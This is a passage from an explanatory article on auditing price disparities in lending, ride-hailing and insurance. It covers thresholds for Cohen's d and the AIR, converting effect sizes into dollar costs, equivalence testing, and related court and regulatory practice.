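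A threshold can also make more alternatives acceptable. Relman Colfax gives the example of a new model that raises the adverse impact ratio (AIR) for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers it for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If every statistically significant worsening ruled out a model, the lender would have to keep the old one, and Black applicants would miss out on a large improvement because of a trivial change for women. With a threshold of 0.90, the lender can adopt the new model, because women's approval rate is still 98% of men's.

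One engineer told Black and colleagues that fair lending teams must consider a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups, and others said it is hard to reduce disparities for all of them at once. If no group's result could worsen at all, a lender would often have no alternative to its existing model.

However, the same rule would allow a model that lowered the AIR for women from 0.99 to 0.91, a substantial drop. It would also reject a model that lowered the AIR for Hispanic applicants from 0.91 to 0.89, however much Black applicants gained. A lender could avoid both results by setting a maximum drop in any group's AIR as well as a minimum level.

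Relman Colfax's method requires a large disparity to start a search for alternatives, but it sets no minimum size for the improvement. Relman Colfax stated that it would not reject an alternative just because it reduced a disparity by a small amount, as long as the reduction was statistically significant.

### Is there a reason for 0.30?

These arguments support having a threshold, but they don't show that it should be 0.30. The only reason Relman Colfax gives for 0.30 is that, in its experience, many financial institutions use it. For approvals, it also explains why 0.90 is better than the 0.80 sometimes used in employment cases. Developers can change an automated model and measure the effects fairly easily, so it makes sense to look for alternatives even when a disparity is modest. The same reasoning would support a low threshold for APRs, but Relman Colfax doesn't say why 0.30 is low enough.

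Its experience is evidence of what lenders do, although it is not entirely independent of the people who promoted the measure. Siskin and Syeed Mansur, who wrote the 2018 recommendation of the SMD with Nicholas Schmidt, led two of the three teams in the Upstart review. Schmidt also co-wrote the paper by Gill and colleagues.

The 0.30 threshold does not match any of Cohen's conventions for d or Sawilowsky's additions to them. Cohen called a correlation of 0.30 medium, but a d of 0.30 between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.15. Someone who confused the two scales would wrongly think that Cohen's conventions supported the threshold.

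The 0.30 threshold could also be justified if it were as strict for interest rates as 0.90 is for approvals, but this is true only in particular circumstances. Suppose that risk scores are normally distributed with the same SD in both groups, that the SMD is 0.30, and that the lender approves everyone on the safer side of a cut-off.

| Approval rate, comparison group | Approval rate, protected group | AIR |
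|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 84% | 76% | 0.90 |
| 95% | 91% | 0.96 |

The SMD threshold of 0.30 and the AIR threshold of 0.90 agree when the lender approves about 84% of the comparison group. If it approves only half, an AIR of 0.90 corresponds to an SMD of about 0.13, so the 0.30 threshold for scores is less than half as strict. In the simulated data that Gill and colleagues used alongside the mortgage records, two models had AIRs of 0.75 and 0.73 for one group, well below 0.90, but their SMDs were only 0.21 and 0.27 in absolute value. A lender that checked only the scores against 0.30 would have passed both models.

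### How other lenders decide

The interviews by Black and colleagues suggest that practice varies more than the phrase "commonly used" implies. Participants named the AIR and the SMD among the usual tests, but firms defined disparate impact differently and set different thresholds for further analysis. One engineer said they had perhaps never seen two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in exactly the same way. The study doesn't report how many firms use 0.30, and none of its participants came from smaller financial institutions.

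Some firms don't rely on such a threshold. A lawyer described an institution that compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and treats a model as low-risk if it doesn't widen the existing difference between groups. Such a firm could accept an SMD far above 0.30 if the groups' past default rates differed enough. Another lawyer's firm often did no statistical testing of models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them.

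Firms also disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a fairer model. Some accept a loss of 1% or 2%, while others accept none. A strict disparity threshold achieves little at a firm that accepts no loss, because the search it triggers will rarely find a fairer model that the firm is willing to use.

Participants attributed much of this variation to regulators, who had provided "no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance", as one lawyer put it. An engineer discussing the acceptable loss of accuracy said the job would be easier if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance "with a number". Lenders have no official number for the SMD either. Relman Colfax ended its review by asking regulators to publish the testing methods they use or expect to see.

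Official guidance can standardise practice. Participants told Black and colleagues that BISG, a method of estimating race from surnames and addresses, became the industry norm after the Bureau published a paper on it. An official threshold for the SMD could also standardise practice, but it might discourage lenders from looking for alternatives when a gap was just below it. Some participants valued the lack of detailed rules because it left them free to try better methods.

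The Bureau is unlikely to provide a numerical threshold soon. Even before it removed disparate impact from its credit rules, it announced that it would not pursue "bias assessment supervisions or enforcement based solely on statistical evidence". An SMD is statistical evidence, so a lender that finds one above 0.30 now has less reason to expect a federal examiner to ask about it.

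## Turning d into money and accumulated cost

A lender with an SMD below 0.30 can still charge one group hundreds of dollars more per loan. To find the amount, multiply d by the SD that the auditor used to calculate it:

raw gap = d × SD

*Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, recommends translating standardised effects into raw units to judge their practical importance. An auditor can then calculate other amounts from the raw gap, as in the table below for the fare example. The table assumes that a regular rider takes 200 trips a year, about four a week, and earns $30,000, and that riders in the higher-priced neighbourhoods together take 2 million trips a year.

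| Amount | Calculation | Result | Question it answers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 0.20 × $6.00 | $1.20 | How much more does the average trip cost? | The SD behind the d |
| Percentage of price | $1.20 / $15.00 | 8% | How large is the gap relative to the fare? | The comparison group's mean fare |
| Yearly cost per person | $1.20 × 200 | $240 | What does a regular rider lose? | Trips per rider |
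| Share of income | $240 / $30,000 | 0.8% | How heavy is the burden? | Riders' incomes |
| Total across customers | $1.20 × 2 million | $2.4 million | How much extra does the whole group pay? | The group's total trips |

Using the wrong SD makes every later figure wrong. Suppose a report gives a d of 0.80 for neighbourhood averages with an SD of $1.50. The gap is $1.20, but a reader who multiplied d by the $6.00 SD of individual trips would get $4.80. If the auditor compared logarithms, the reader also has to convert the result back into a ratio. In the fare example with lognormal fares, multiplying the d of 0.179 by the log SD of 0.370 gives 0.066, and e^0.066 is 1.068, so the median fare is 6.8% higher.

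Percentages help compare products with different prices, but they can make a small gap on a cheap product look large. An extra 20% on a $2 bus ticket is 40 cents, while an extra 2% on a $1,500 insurance premium is $30.

The yearly cost depends on how often people buy, and the average may not match anyone's actual use. If half the riders take 20 trips a year and the other half take 380, the average is 200, but the extra cost is $24 for one half and $456 for the other. Chicago's public records omit all rider details, so an auditor there could estimate a citywide total but would need a survey or company data to estimate a yearly cost per person. Neither figure includes the harm to people who stop using the service because of the price, since they pay no extra fare.

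An extra $240 is 0.8% of an income of $30,000 but 0.16% of an income of $150,000. Auditors who use a neighbourhood's average income may misjudge this share, because ride-hailing customers may earn more or less than their neighbours. The total extra cost across customers is useful for setting a refund or deciding which company to investigate first, but it is a poor measure of hardship because it grows with the size of the company.

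Uncertainty in the gap carries over to these amounts. With 1,000 trips in each group, the 95% confidence interval, a range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, is about $0.67 to $1.73. The yearly cost could plausibly be between $135 and $345.

### When the label and the bill disagree

The gap that costs a regular rider $240 a year is small by Cohen's conventions. Including airport trips could reduce d from 0.20 to 0.10, but the rider would still pay an extra $240 a year.

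The opposite error, taking a large d to mean a large cost, is most likely when a price hardly varies. Suppose a supermarket chain charges nearly the same for a carton of milk everywhere, with an SD of 5 cents, and the average price is 4 cents higher in one group of neighbourhoods than in another. That is a d of 0.80, a large difference by Cohen's conventions. A household in the higher-priced group that buys 100 cartons a year pays an average of $4 extra.

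A large d for a gap of a few cents can still be worth investigating. The gap is large relative to ordinary price variation, which may point to a deliberate pricing rule that might also apply to more expensive goods. If the chain sells 10 million cartons a year in those neighbourhoods, it collects an extra $400,000. But an auditor who ranked the two cases by d would put the milk well ahead of the fares.

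### Who pays the difference

A mean gap of $1.20 could arise because every trip costs $1.20 more or because 5% of trips carry a $24 surcharge. If the surcharges fall at random, a rider who takes 200 trips a year can expect about ten of them, or $240 in total. But if they always fall on the same 5% of riders, perhaps because those riders start work before dawn, each of them pays $4,800 a year more and the others pay nothing extra. If all riders take the same number of trips, the mean and d across trips are the same whether the surcharges are random or concentrated, so an auditor needs records that link trips to riders to tell the difference.

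A modest shift in the mean can also greatly change a group's share of the highest prices. The table below uses the means and d from the fare example, assuming that each group takes half the trips. Only the spread and shape of the distributions differ.

| Distribution of fares | Trips over $30 per 1,000, first group | Trips over $30 per 1,000, second group | Second group's share of trips over $30 |
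|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, SD of $6.00 in both groups | 6 | 11 | 63% |
| Lognormal, SDs of $5.50 and $6.46 | 17 | 36 | 69% |
| Normal, SDs of $5.50 and $6.46 | 3 | 16 | 84% |

Even with equal SDs, the second group takes nearly twice as many trips over $30 as the first. Few fares are that high, and a small shift in a normal curve changes the number in its tail by a large proportion. With slightly different SDs, the second group takes five times as many. An auditor can't reliably calculate these ratios from d, because they depend so much on the shape of the distribution. It is better to count the trips over $30 in each group.

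### Batting averages and small effects that add up

The rider's $240 is the sum of 200 small differences. Psychologists have long argued that small effects can matter because they accumulate, and a well-known illustration comes from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variation in the result of a single at-bat, one turn at hitting the ball, is due to differences in skill between major league players. Batting averages, the share of at-bats in which each player gets a hit, had a mean of about 0.270 and an SD of about 0.025. An at-bat either produces a hit or doesn't, so the variance of the result is 0.270 × 0.730, and

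share due to skill = 0.025² / (0.270 × 0.730) = 0.003

or about a third of 1%. Abelson asked staff and graduate students in Yale's psychology department to guess the figure, and the median of their 61 guesses was 25%.

Skill matters much more over a season than in a single at-bat. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, put a typical season at about 550 at-bats. Averaging over that many at-bats divides the variance due to chance by 550, so by Abelson's figures skill accounts for about 64% of the variation in players' season averages. A player who bats 0.320 would get 55 more hits in a season than one who bats 0.220.

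Averaging fares by neighbourhood raises d, and adding them up over a year can raise it for the same reason. If every rider takes 200 trips and fares vary only by chance around the group's mean, yearly spending has an SD of $6 × √200, or $85, and the $240 gap between groups is a d of 2.8. But if some people ride much more than others and yearly spending has an SD of $2,000, the same gap is a d of 0.12. An auditor therefore can't infer the yearly d from the d for a single trip alone, even though the extra cost is $240 in both cases.

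Abelson's result is surprising partly because it measures effects as a percentage of variance, which squares them. Funder and Ozer illustrate the problem with a game in which someone tosses a 5-cent coin and a 10-cent coin and keeps any that land heads. The correlation with the winnings is 0.45 for the 5-cent coin and 0.89 for the 10-cent coin, about the same two-to-one ratio as their values. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, as if the 10-cent coin mattered four times as much. James Hanley, an epidemiologist, offered another explanation in a 1986 draft reply to Abelson, that individual yes-or-no outcomes are inherently hard to predict.

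Funder and Ozer call Cohen's labels meaningless without a frame of reference, and report that Cohen told friends he regretted suggesting them. They propose their own benchmarks for correlations, which account for repeated effects. The table gives the equivalent d for two groups of equal size.

| r | Equivalent d | Funder and Ozer's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | Very small for a single event, but possibly consequential fairly soon |
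| 0.10 | 0.20 | Small for a single event, but possibly more consequential over time |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | Medium, and of some practical use even in the short run |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | Large, and potentially powerful in both the short and the long run |
| 0.40 or more | 0.87 or more | Very large, and probably an overestimate |

The fare example falls in the second row, which describes it better than "small" alone. But these benchmarks are for psychological research and don't transfer well to prices. A d of 0.90 is often an overestimate in a small psychology experiment but may be exactly right when calculated from all of a company's sales. The benchmarks also don't reflect how many purchases people make or how much money is involved.

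### The aspirin trial

In another common example, about half the participants in a medical trial took a small daily dose of aspirin and the rest took a placebo. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was only 0.034, equivalent to a d of about 0.07. But the researchers decided it would be unethical to continue and told the placebo group to start taking aspirin, according to East Carolina University's *Cohen's Conventions for Small, Medium, and Large Effects*. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* notes that aspirin had cut the risk of a heart attack by about half. Funder and Ozer put the benefit at 85 fewer heart attacks in a group of about 11,000 people.

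The correlation was so low because few people in either group had a heart attack. In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) repeat an analogy with bulletproof vests. A vest greatly improves the chances of someone who gets shot, but its effect looks tiny in a study of millions of people, most of whom don't get shot. They argue that the aspirin trial therefore doesn't support a general claim that small effects matter, because psychologists rarely study groups in which most people have no chance of benefiting.

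Price auditors often study such groups. The $24 surcharges, for instance, produce a d of only 0.17 because most trips don't have one. The aspirin trial is a good analogy for this kind of gap, in which a few people gain or lose a lot, but not for a gap of $1.20 on every trip.

### Does accumulation need evidence?

Psychologists studying the Implicit Association Test have disagreed about accumulation. Two teams combined studies of whether scores on the race version of the test predict how people judge or treat others. One found an average correlation of 0.236 and the other 0.148. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, attributed most of the difference to which results each team included. The team with the lower estimate included 33 correlations for the treatment of white people, which averaged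 close to zero. Greenwald and colleagues argued that even the lower figure could matter to society, because a small bias can affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly.

Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2015) replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that the test does not predict discrimination well and that the societal significance of such small effects is unknown. If 50 employers each lean slightly against the same applicant, the harm adds up, but if some lean against the applicant and others lean in favor, much of it cancels out. Correlations from separate studies don't show which of these happens, so they can't settle the disagreement alone.

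In 2022, Götz and colleagues argued more broadly that small effects are the "indispensable foundation" of a cumulative psychology and that some have real consequences over time and at scale. Primbs and colleagues responded that anyone who claims an effect accumulates needs evidence, or at least reasoning that evidence could disprove. They noted that researchers had not demonstrated the accumulation that Götz and colleagues cited for the Implicit Association Test. They also feared that authors would use the argument to defend any effect, however trivial.

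Funder and Ozer had already acknowledged that not all effects accumulate. People may respond less to something that happens repeatedly, or recover between occasions. Primbs and colleagues are right that accumulation needs to be shown. This is easier for prices than for psychological effects, because money adds up exactly. A rider may get used to an extra $1.20 charge but still pays the full amount the 200th time. An auditor has to show that the gap recurs in the same direction for the same people.

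### Fares, premiums and loans

Ride-hailing fares can meet this condition, because people use the service often and tend to travel to and from the same places. But suppose riders in one neighbourhood pay $1.20 extra in the morning and $1.20 less in the evening, because drivers gather in different parts of the city at those times. Someone who commutes both ways pays nothing extra over the year, although an audit of morning fares would find a gap. An auditor with account records could compare what each rider paid in each half of the year with the expected fare for the same trips. If the same riders paid more than expected in both halves, the gap is accumulating. Without such records, the $240 is an estimate for a hypothetical rider, and a report should say so.

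Insurance premiums usually recur once a year, so an auditor shouldn't multiply an annual figure by 12. The £28 gap in Luton would reach £280 in ten years only for drivers who faced the same difference at every renewal. Some will move or switch to a cheaper insurer. Customers who rarely compare prices are more likely to pay the difference year after year, so the average may understate how much extra they pay.

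The lender sets the rate on a fixed-rate loan once, and a borrower charged a higher rate pays the extra interest every month. The cost therefore accumulates even if the borrower never deals with the lender again. The total depends on how long the borrower keeps the loan, because repaying early or refinancing ends the extra payments.

Over long periods, households also lose what they could have earned on the money. An extra $240 a year comes to $7,200 over 30 years. A household that could have invested it at 4% a year would be about $13,500 worse off. The higher figure is appropriate only if there is reason to think the household would have saved the money.

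### Mortgage interest in basis points

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, estimated that higher interest rates cost Black and Latino mortgage borrowers in the United States over $450 million a year, compared with other borrowers of equivalent credit risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed some of the loans. These companies protect investors against default and charge fees based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Because the fees already cover credit risk, that risk shouldn't explain why borrowers in the same fee category pay different rates.

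In a 2019 working paper, the researchers put the gap at 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for home-purchase loans and 3.6 for refinancing. They estimated the total at $765 million a year. The published paper's total is much lower, even though it also covers loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA).

On a $250,000 loan at 4.5% over 30 years, an extra 7.9 basis points adds about $12 a month, or $141 a year. If interest rates had an SD of 50 basis points, the gap would be a d of 0.16, which is below small by Cohen's conventions. A lender using the 0.30 threshold would take no action until the gap exceeded 15 basis points, or about $22 a month. A reader given only the d would not know the monthly cost, that the total ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, or that the disparities were especially large in neighbourhoods with many minority residents.

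But an interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. Borrowers can pay "discount points" up front for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, found that differences in discount points offset racial and ethnic gaps in interest rates. Lenders offered minority and white borrowers the same combinations of rates and points, but the two groups tended to choose different ones. Total fees did not differ by race or ethnicity.

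If the borrower in the example paid $700 less up front in exchange for the higher rate, the extra $12 a month would take about five years to use up the saving. Someone who sold the home after three years would have come out ahead. The extra interest therefore overstates the cost for anyone who paid less up front.

Other evidence suggests that upfront payments don't always cancel the gap. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* reports an analysis that included discount points as well as interest. On a $200,000 home purchase loan, Black borrowers paid $1,583 more than similar white borrowers for a conventional mortgage and $542 more for an FHA one. To measure what a gap in mortgage rates costs borrowers, an auditor should therefore add up the interest, points and fees over the time borrowers typically keep their loans.

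## Deciding in advance what size of gap matters

An auditor who knows that a gap costs a regular rider $240 a year still has to decide whether that is too much. It is best to decide before seeing the result, by setting a tolerance, which is the largest gap the audit will accept. Unlike the labels small, medium and large, a tolerance is chosen for the particular prices being audited, and the person who chose it can be asked to defend it.

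### Who sets the tolerance, and on what grounds

A regulator can set one tolerance for a whole industry, which makes companies' results comparable. A company can set its own for internal checks, but because it benefits from a loose tolerance, it should publish the figure and its reasons before the audit starts. An outside auditor can propose a tolerance after asking customers what extra cost would matter to them.

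The most direct basis for setting a tolerance is the cost to customers. Suppose a city decides that a rider's neighbourhood should not add more than $120 a year to a regular rider's fares. At 200 trips a year, that is a tolerance of 60 cents a trip, half the $1.20 gap in the fare example. The tolerance can be lower if the company could reduce the gap cheaply. Common practice is a weaker basis, although it is the only one Relman Colfax gave for the lenders' threshold of 0.30. The auditor also has to say whether the tolerance applies to the raw gap or to an adjusted gap, which already allows for differences in cost. Sixty cents may be strict for a raw gap but generous for an adjusted one.

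Someone who already knows the gap is 65 cents can easily justify tolerating 70 cents. Huang and Hooker therefore propose fixing every choice before anyone looks at the data, including how to assign customers to groups, which price to compare, which factors to adjust for and how many quotes to collect. They also advise requesting all the quotes within a short time, in case the company updates its software, and storing the data with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes.

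### Dollars, percentages and d

An auditor can state the same tolerance in dollars, as a percentage of the average fare, or as Cohen's d. If the average fare is $15 and the standard deviation is $6, a tolerance of 60 cents is 4% of the average fare and a d of 0.10. The table shows the largest gap each version allows when fares change.

| Fares | Tolerance of $0.60 | Tolerance of 4% | Tolerance of d = 0.10 |
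|---|---|---|---|
| Average $15, SD $6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| More variable: average $15, SD $12 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Less variable: average $15, SD $3 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| All fares up 20%: average $18, SD $7.20 | $0.60 | $0.72 | $0.72 |

Like the lenders' threshold, a tolerance set in d allows larger dollar gaps as prices become more variable. The $1.20 gap is twice the limit when the SD is $6 but just meets it when the SD is $12. An auditor who has to use d, perhaps because a lender's policy requires it, can prevent this by fixing the SD in advance.

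Inflation makes a dollar tolerance stricter unless someone updates it. A percentage adjusts automatically, but a 4% tolerance allows an extra $60 on a $1,500 insurance premium. For a single service such as ride-hailing, a dollar tolerance with a stated rule for updating it is the easiest for customers to check.

### How precisely the auditor knows the gap

A sample of trips gives only an estimate of the gap, so the auditor needs a confidence interval before comparing it with the tolerance. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For the raw gap, it is

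gap ± 1.96 × SE(gap), where SE(gap) = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

SE stands for standard error, and the other symbols have the same meanings as in the formula for d. The interval for d is d ± 1.96 × SE(d), where approximately

SE(d) = √( (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)) )

The first term reflects uncertainty about the two means and the second reflects uncertainty about the SD. The second is tiny when d is small, as it usually is for prices. In the fare example, the formulas give these results for different numbers of trips:

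| Trips per group | 95% interval for the raw gap | 95% interval for d |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −$0.46 to $2.86 | −0.08 to 0.48 |
| 1,000 | $0.67 to $1.73 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.18 to $1.22 | 0.197 to 0.203 |

With 1,000 trips in each group, the true d could plausibly be well below Cohen's threshold for a small effect or close to the lenders' 0.30. An audit that reports only "d = 0.20, small" omits this uncertainty.

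Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so even a two-cent gap is statistically significant with a million trips in each group. Two large groups of riders almost never have average fares that match to the cent, if only because they take slightly different trips, so a test on millions of trips will nearly always find a significant gap. If the auditor has every trip from a given month, that month's gap has no sampling error, and the confidence interval matters only for wider conclusions, such as whether the same pricing system would produce a similar gap next month.

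Readers may not agree with the auditor's tolerance. *The Least Difference in Means* (Corliss, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a statistic that lets readers apply their own. It is the smallest difference plausible given the data, or zero if the data are compatible with no difference. In the fare example with 1,000 trips per group, it is about 76 cents. A reader whose limit is 50 cents can conclude that the gap exceeds it, but a reader whose limit is $1 can't.

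### Many trips from few neighbourhoods

These formulas assume that each trip provides independent evidence, but trips from the same neighbourhood share traffic, driver supply and local surge pricing. Ignoring this makes the interval too narrow. If each neighbourhood contributes m trips and a share ρ of the variance within each group lies between neighbourhoods, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

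√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose each group's 1,000 trips come from ten neighbourhoods, with 100 trips from each, and ρ is 0.0625, as in the earlier example of neighbourhood averages. The factor is 2.7, so the standard error rises from 27 cents to 72 cents. With so few neighbourhoods, the auditor should also replace the multiplier 1.96 with about 2.10. The 95% interval then runs from −$0.31 to $2.71, and the gap is no longer statistically significant.

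The auditor needs data from more neighbourhoods, because more trips from the same ones would barely reduce the standard error. It depends mainly on how much the ten neighbourhoods in each group differ from one another, so it would still be 67 cents with 100,000 trips from each. Statistical software can calculate cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for this grouping, but they are unreliable with few clusters. Repeated trips by the same rider cause a similar problem.

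### Testing whether the gap is small enough

A significance test starts by assuming there is no gap. If the result is not significant, the company appears to have passed, even if the sample was too small to detect a serious overcharge. An equivalence test starts by assuming the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the company passes only if the data rule this out. Donald Schuirmann set out the usual method in 1987 for drug regulation, where a manufacturer must show that two versions of a medicine reach the bloodstream to nearly the same extent.

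For a tolerance of 60 cents, the steps are:

1. Calculate the gap and its standard error, allowing for clusters.
2. Calculate the 90% confidence interval, which is the gap ± 1.645 standard errors.
3. Compare the interval with the range from −$0.60 to $0.60.

The company passes if the whole interval lies inside the range and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses either limit, the auditor does not have enough information to decide. The table assumes independent trips and an SD of $6.

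| Gap found | Trips per group | 90% interval | Statistically significant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 10,000 | $0.06 to $0.34 | Yes | Pass |
| $0.20 | 100 | −$1.20 to $1.60 | No | Insufficient information |
| $0.70 | 10,000 | $0.56 to $0.84 | Yes | Insufficient information |
| $1.20 | 1,000 | $0.76 to $1.64 | Yes | Fail |

A significance test would reverse the top two verdicts. It would flag the company with a well-measured gap of 20 cents and clear the company with too little data.

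The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One rules out a gap of 60 cents or more against the second group, and the other rules out a gap of 60 cents or more in its favour. An auditor concerned only that the second group is overcharged can use just the first test, but has to say so in advance.

Huang and Hooker argue that the company should bear the burden of proof because it controls the pricing system. This burden also gives the company a reason to supply more data, whereas a company facing a significance test benefits from supplying less. But a small company with fair prices may not have enough customers to pass. Even a large one needs a big sample if its gap is close to the tolerance. For an 80% chance of passing, it would need about 5,000 independent trips per group if the true gap were 30 cents, and about 44,500 if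 it were 50 cents. An audit therefore needs a plan for cases with too little data, such as a deadline for collecting more.

### Car insurance in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied this method to car insurance premiums that the news organisation ProPublica had collected in Illinois. The data cover 34 insurers and 923 zip codes. Every premium is for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. Premiums averaged $482 a year in the 104 zip codes where at least half the residents weren't white, and $356 elsewhere. Dividing that raw gap of $126 by the SD of $148 gives a d of 0.85. The state's estimate of risk, the average cost of claims per insured vehicle, was only 12% higher in the minority zip codes.

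For each insurer, the researchers used a regression to compare zip codes with the same estimated risk, adjusting for whether each was in Chicago. The usual standard errors for a regression assume that prices vary randomly around the model's predictions, by a similar amount everywhere. But an insurer's software always gives the same customer the same quote, so whatever the regression can't explain comes from the difference between the insurer's formula and the auditor's simpler one. These errors can be systematically larger in some areas, for instance if the insurer multiplies premiums by a territory factor.

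The correction uses the errors observed in each zip code instead of assuming a common spread. In the simplest case, with two groups and no other factors, it amounts to using each group's own SD instead of the pooled one. If premiums had an SD of $200 in the 104 minority zip codes and $100 in the other 819, the usual standard error would be about $12 and the corrected one about $20. If the two SDs were the other way round, the usual figure would be $20 and the corrected one $12. The full version, called HC3, has the same form as a long-established correction for unequal spread:

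variance = (XᵀX)⁻¹ × [sum of xᵢxᵢᵀrᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ)²] × (XᵀX)⁻¹

Here xᵢ holds the factors for zip code i, X contains all of these rows, rᵢ is the zip code's error, and hᵢ measures how strongly the zip code influences the fit. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal entries. Across the 34 insurers, the corrected standard error for the racial gap ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual one.

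The researchers required each insurer to meet two tolerances. The gap could not exceed $18.51, which is 5% of the average premium, and the ratio of premiums had to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed, with gaps of $34 to $158 a year. These amounts are percentage gaps, from 9% to 43%, applied to the $370 average for all insurers, so the extra cost at a particular insurer could be higher or lower. The correction changed none of the verdicts, because the gaps were large enough to be significant with either standard error.

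The choice of tolerance mattered much more than the choice of standard error. The second tolerance, the ratio limits, had no effect because any insurer within 5% is also within those limits. If the ratio limits had been the only tolerance, the published intervals would give 17 passes, nine fails and eight cases of insufficient information. According to the paper, none of the intervals comes near the upper limit for the ratio, but its full results contradict this.

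### The test for proxies

Huang and Hooker also tested whether the risk estimate acted as a proxy for race. They ran each insurer's regression with and without the racial make-up of the zip code. If the risk estimate mattered less once race was included, it had been picking up part of the racial difference. They flagged an insurer if this shift was statistically significant and larger than 10%, a threshold they describe as their own judgement.

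What they call standard practice treats the two regressions as independent and adds their variances. By that method, none of the 34 shifts was significant. But both regressions use the same premiums, so their errors rise and fall together. The correct variance subtracts the shared part:

variance of (a − b) = variance of a + variance of b − 2 × covariance of a and b

This reduced the standard errors by 92% on average. All 34 shifts became significant, and 16 exceeded the 10% threshold, with the largest at 22%. At Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the shift was 12.5%, and its test statistic rose from 1.3 to 15.7. It is unclear how often auditors make the original mistake. Huang and Hooker link it to a 1978 test by the economist Jerry Hausman, but that test subtracts one variance from the other.

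The result also depends on the price gap more than it appears to. Under the standard formula for omitted-variable bias, the shift equals the racial gap in premiums multiplied by a measure of how closely risk and race overlap across zip codes. This overlap is almost the same for every insurer because they cover nearly the same zip codes, so an insurer with a clear racial gap will also have a clear shift.

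The 10% threshold applies to the shift relative to how strongly the insurer's prices follow risk, so it doesn't pick out the largest dollar gaps. It flagged USAA Casualty, with a gap of $35, but not Metropolitan Group Property and Casualty, with a gap of $120. An auditor concerned about what customers pay would do better to start with the dollar gap.

The data limit both tests. The racial make-up of a zip code doesn't identify individual customers, and one imaginary driver can't represent all of them. The risk estimates date from 2012 to 2014, but the premiums are from 2017. The insurance industry objected that the state's average is a poor substitute for each company's own claims forecasts. Risks that the average misses could explain part of the gap. The standard errors treat zip codes as independent, although neighbouring ones often share a pricing territory, so the intervals may be too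 narrow. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any insurer.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.80 limit comes from US employment guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants, it meets the rule by hiring at least 40% of Black applicants. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, points out that US lending law doesn't adopt the rule, although researchers often use it as a convention.

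The rule doesn't carry over well to prices. A ratio of 0.80 allows one group to pay 25% more than another. On a $15 fare, that is $3.75 more per trip, or $750 a year for someone who takes 200 trips. The ratio also depends on which part of the price the auditor counts. If one group pays 6% interest and another pays 7%, the ratio is 0.86 and the lender passes. But if the lender borrows at 5%, its margins are 1 and 2 percentage points, and it fails with a ratio of 0.50.

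### How US courts treat small gaps

US courts disagree about whether plaintiffs in disparate impact cases must show that a gap is large as well as statistically significant. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York reviewed an exam for promotion to police sergeant. About 78% of Black candidates and 90% of white candidates passed the written part, a ratio of 0.87. The difference was statistically significant, but the court considered it too small, noting that it would not have been significant if two more Black candidates had passed.

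The federal appeals court in Boston took the opposite view in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a case about drug tests on police officers' hair. About 1.3% of Black officers and 0.3% of white officers tested positive. The ratio of pass rates was 0.99, well within the four-fifths rule, but Black officers were more than four times as likely to fail. The court held that the officers didn't have to prove practical significance to establish a disparate impact, though the city could still try to justify the test at the next stage.

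A large gap doesn't guarantee that a plaintiff will win, either. *Southwest Fair Housing Council v. Maricopa Domestic Water Improvement District* (2021) concerned an Arizona water supplier that required a deposit of $180 from new public housing customers and $55 from other customers. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the supplier because it accepted the business reasons for the deposit. None of these decisions sets a dollar amount above which a gap is too large.

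### Insurance regulators

Huang and Hooker describe a 2023 draft from Colorado's insurance regulators that would set numerical thresholds for life insurers. Insurers would estimate customers' race from their names and addresses, then test for differences between racial groups. An insurer would pass if the differences weren't statistically significant at the 5% level. If they were, it could still pass if they were below 5 percentage points for approval rates or 5% of the average premium for prices.

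The second step keeps large insurers from failing because of trivial gaps, but the first step lets an insurer with few customers pass despite a serious gap. If the estimated gap is 10% and its 95% interval runs from −2% to 22%, the insurer passes, whereas an equivalence test would be inconclusive for lack of data.

New York's 2024 proposal lists several measures, including the AIR and the SMD that lenders use. According to Huang and Hooker, the proposal doesn't settle whether insurers should adjust for legitimate risk factors before calculating these measures. Two insurers with the same prices could therefore report very different results.

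### Federal rules in late 2026

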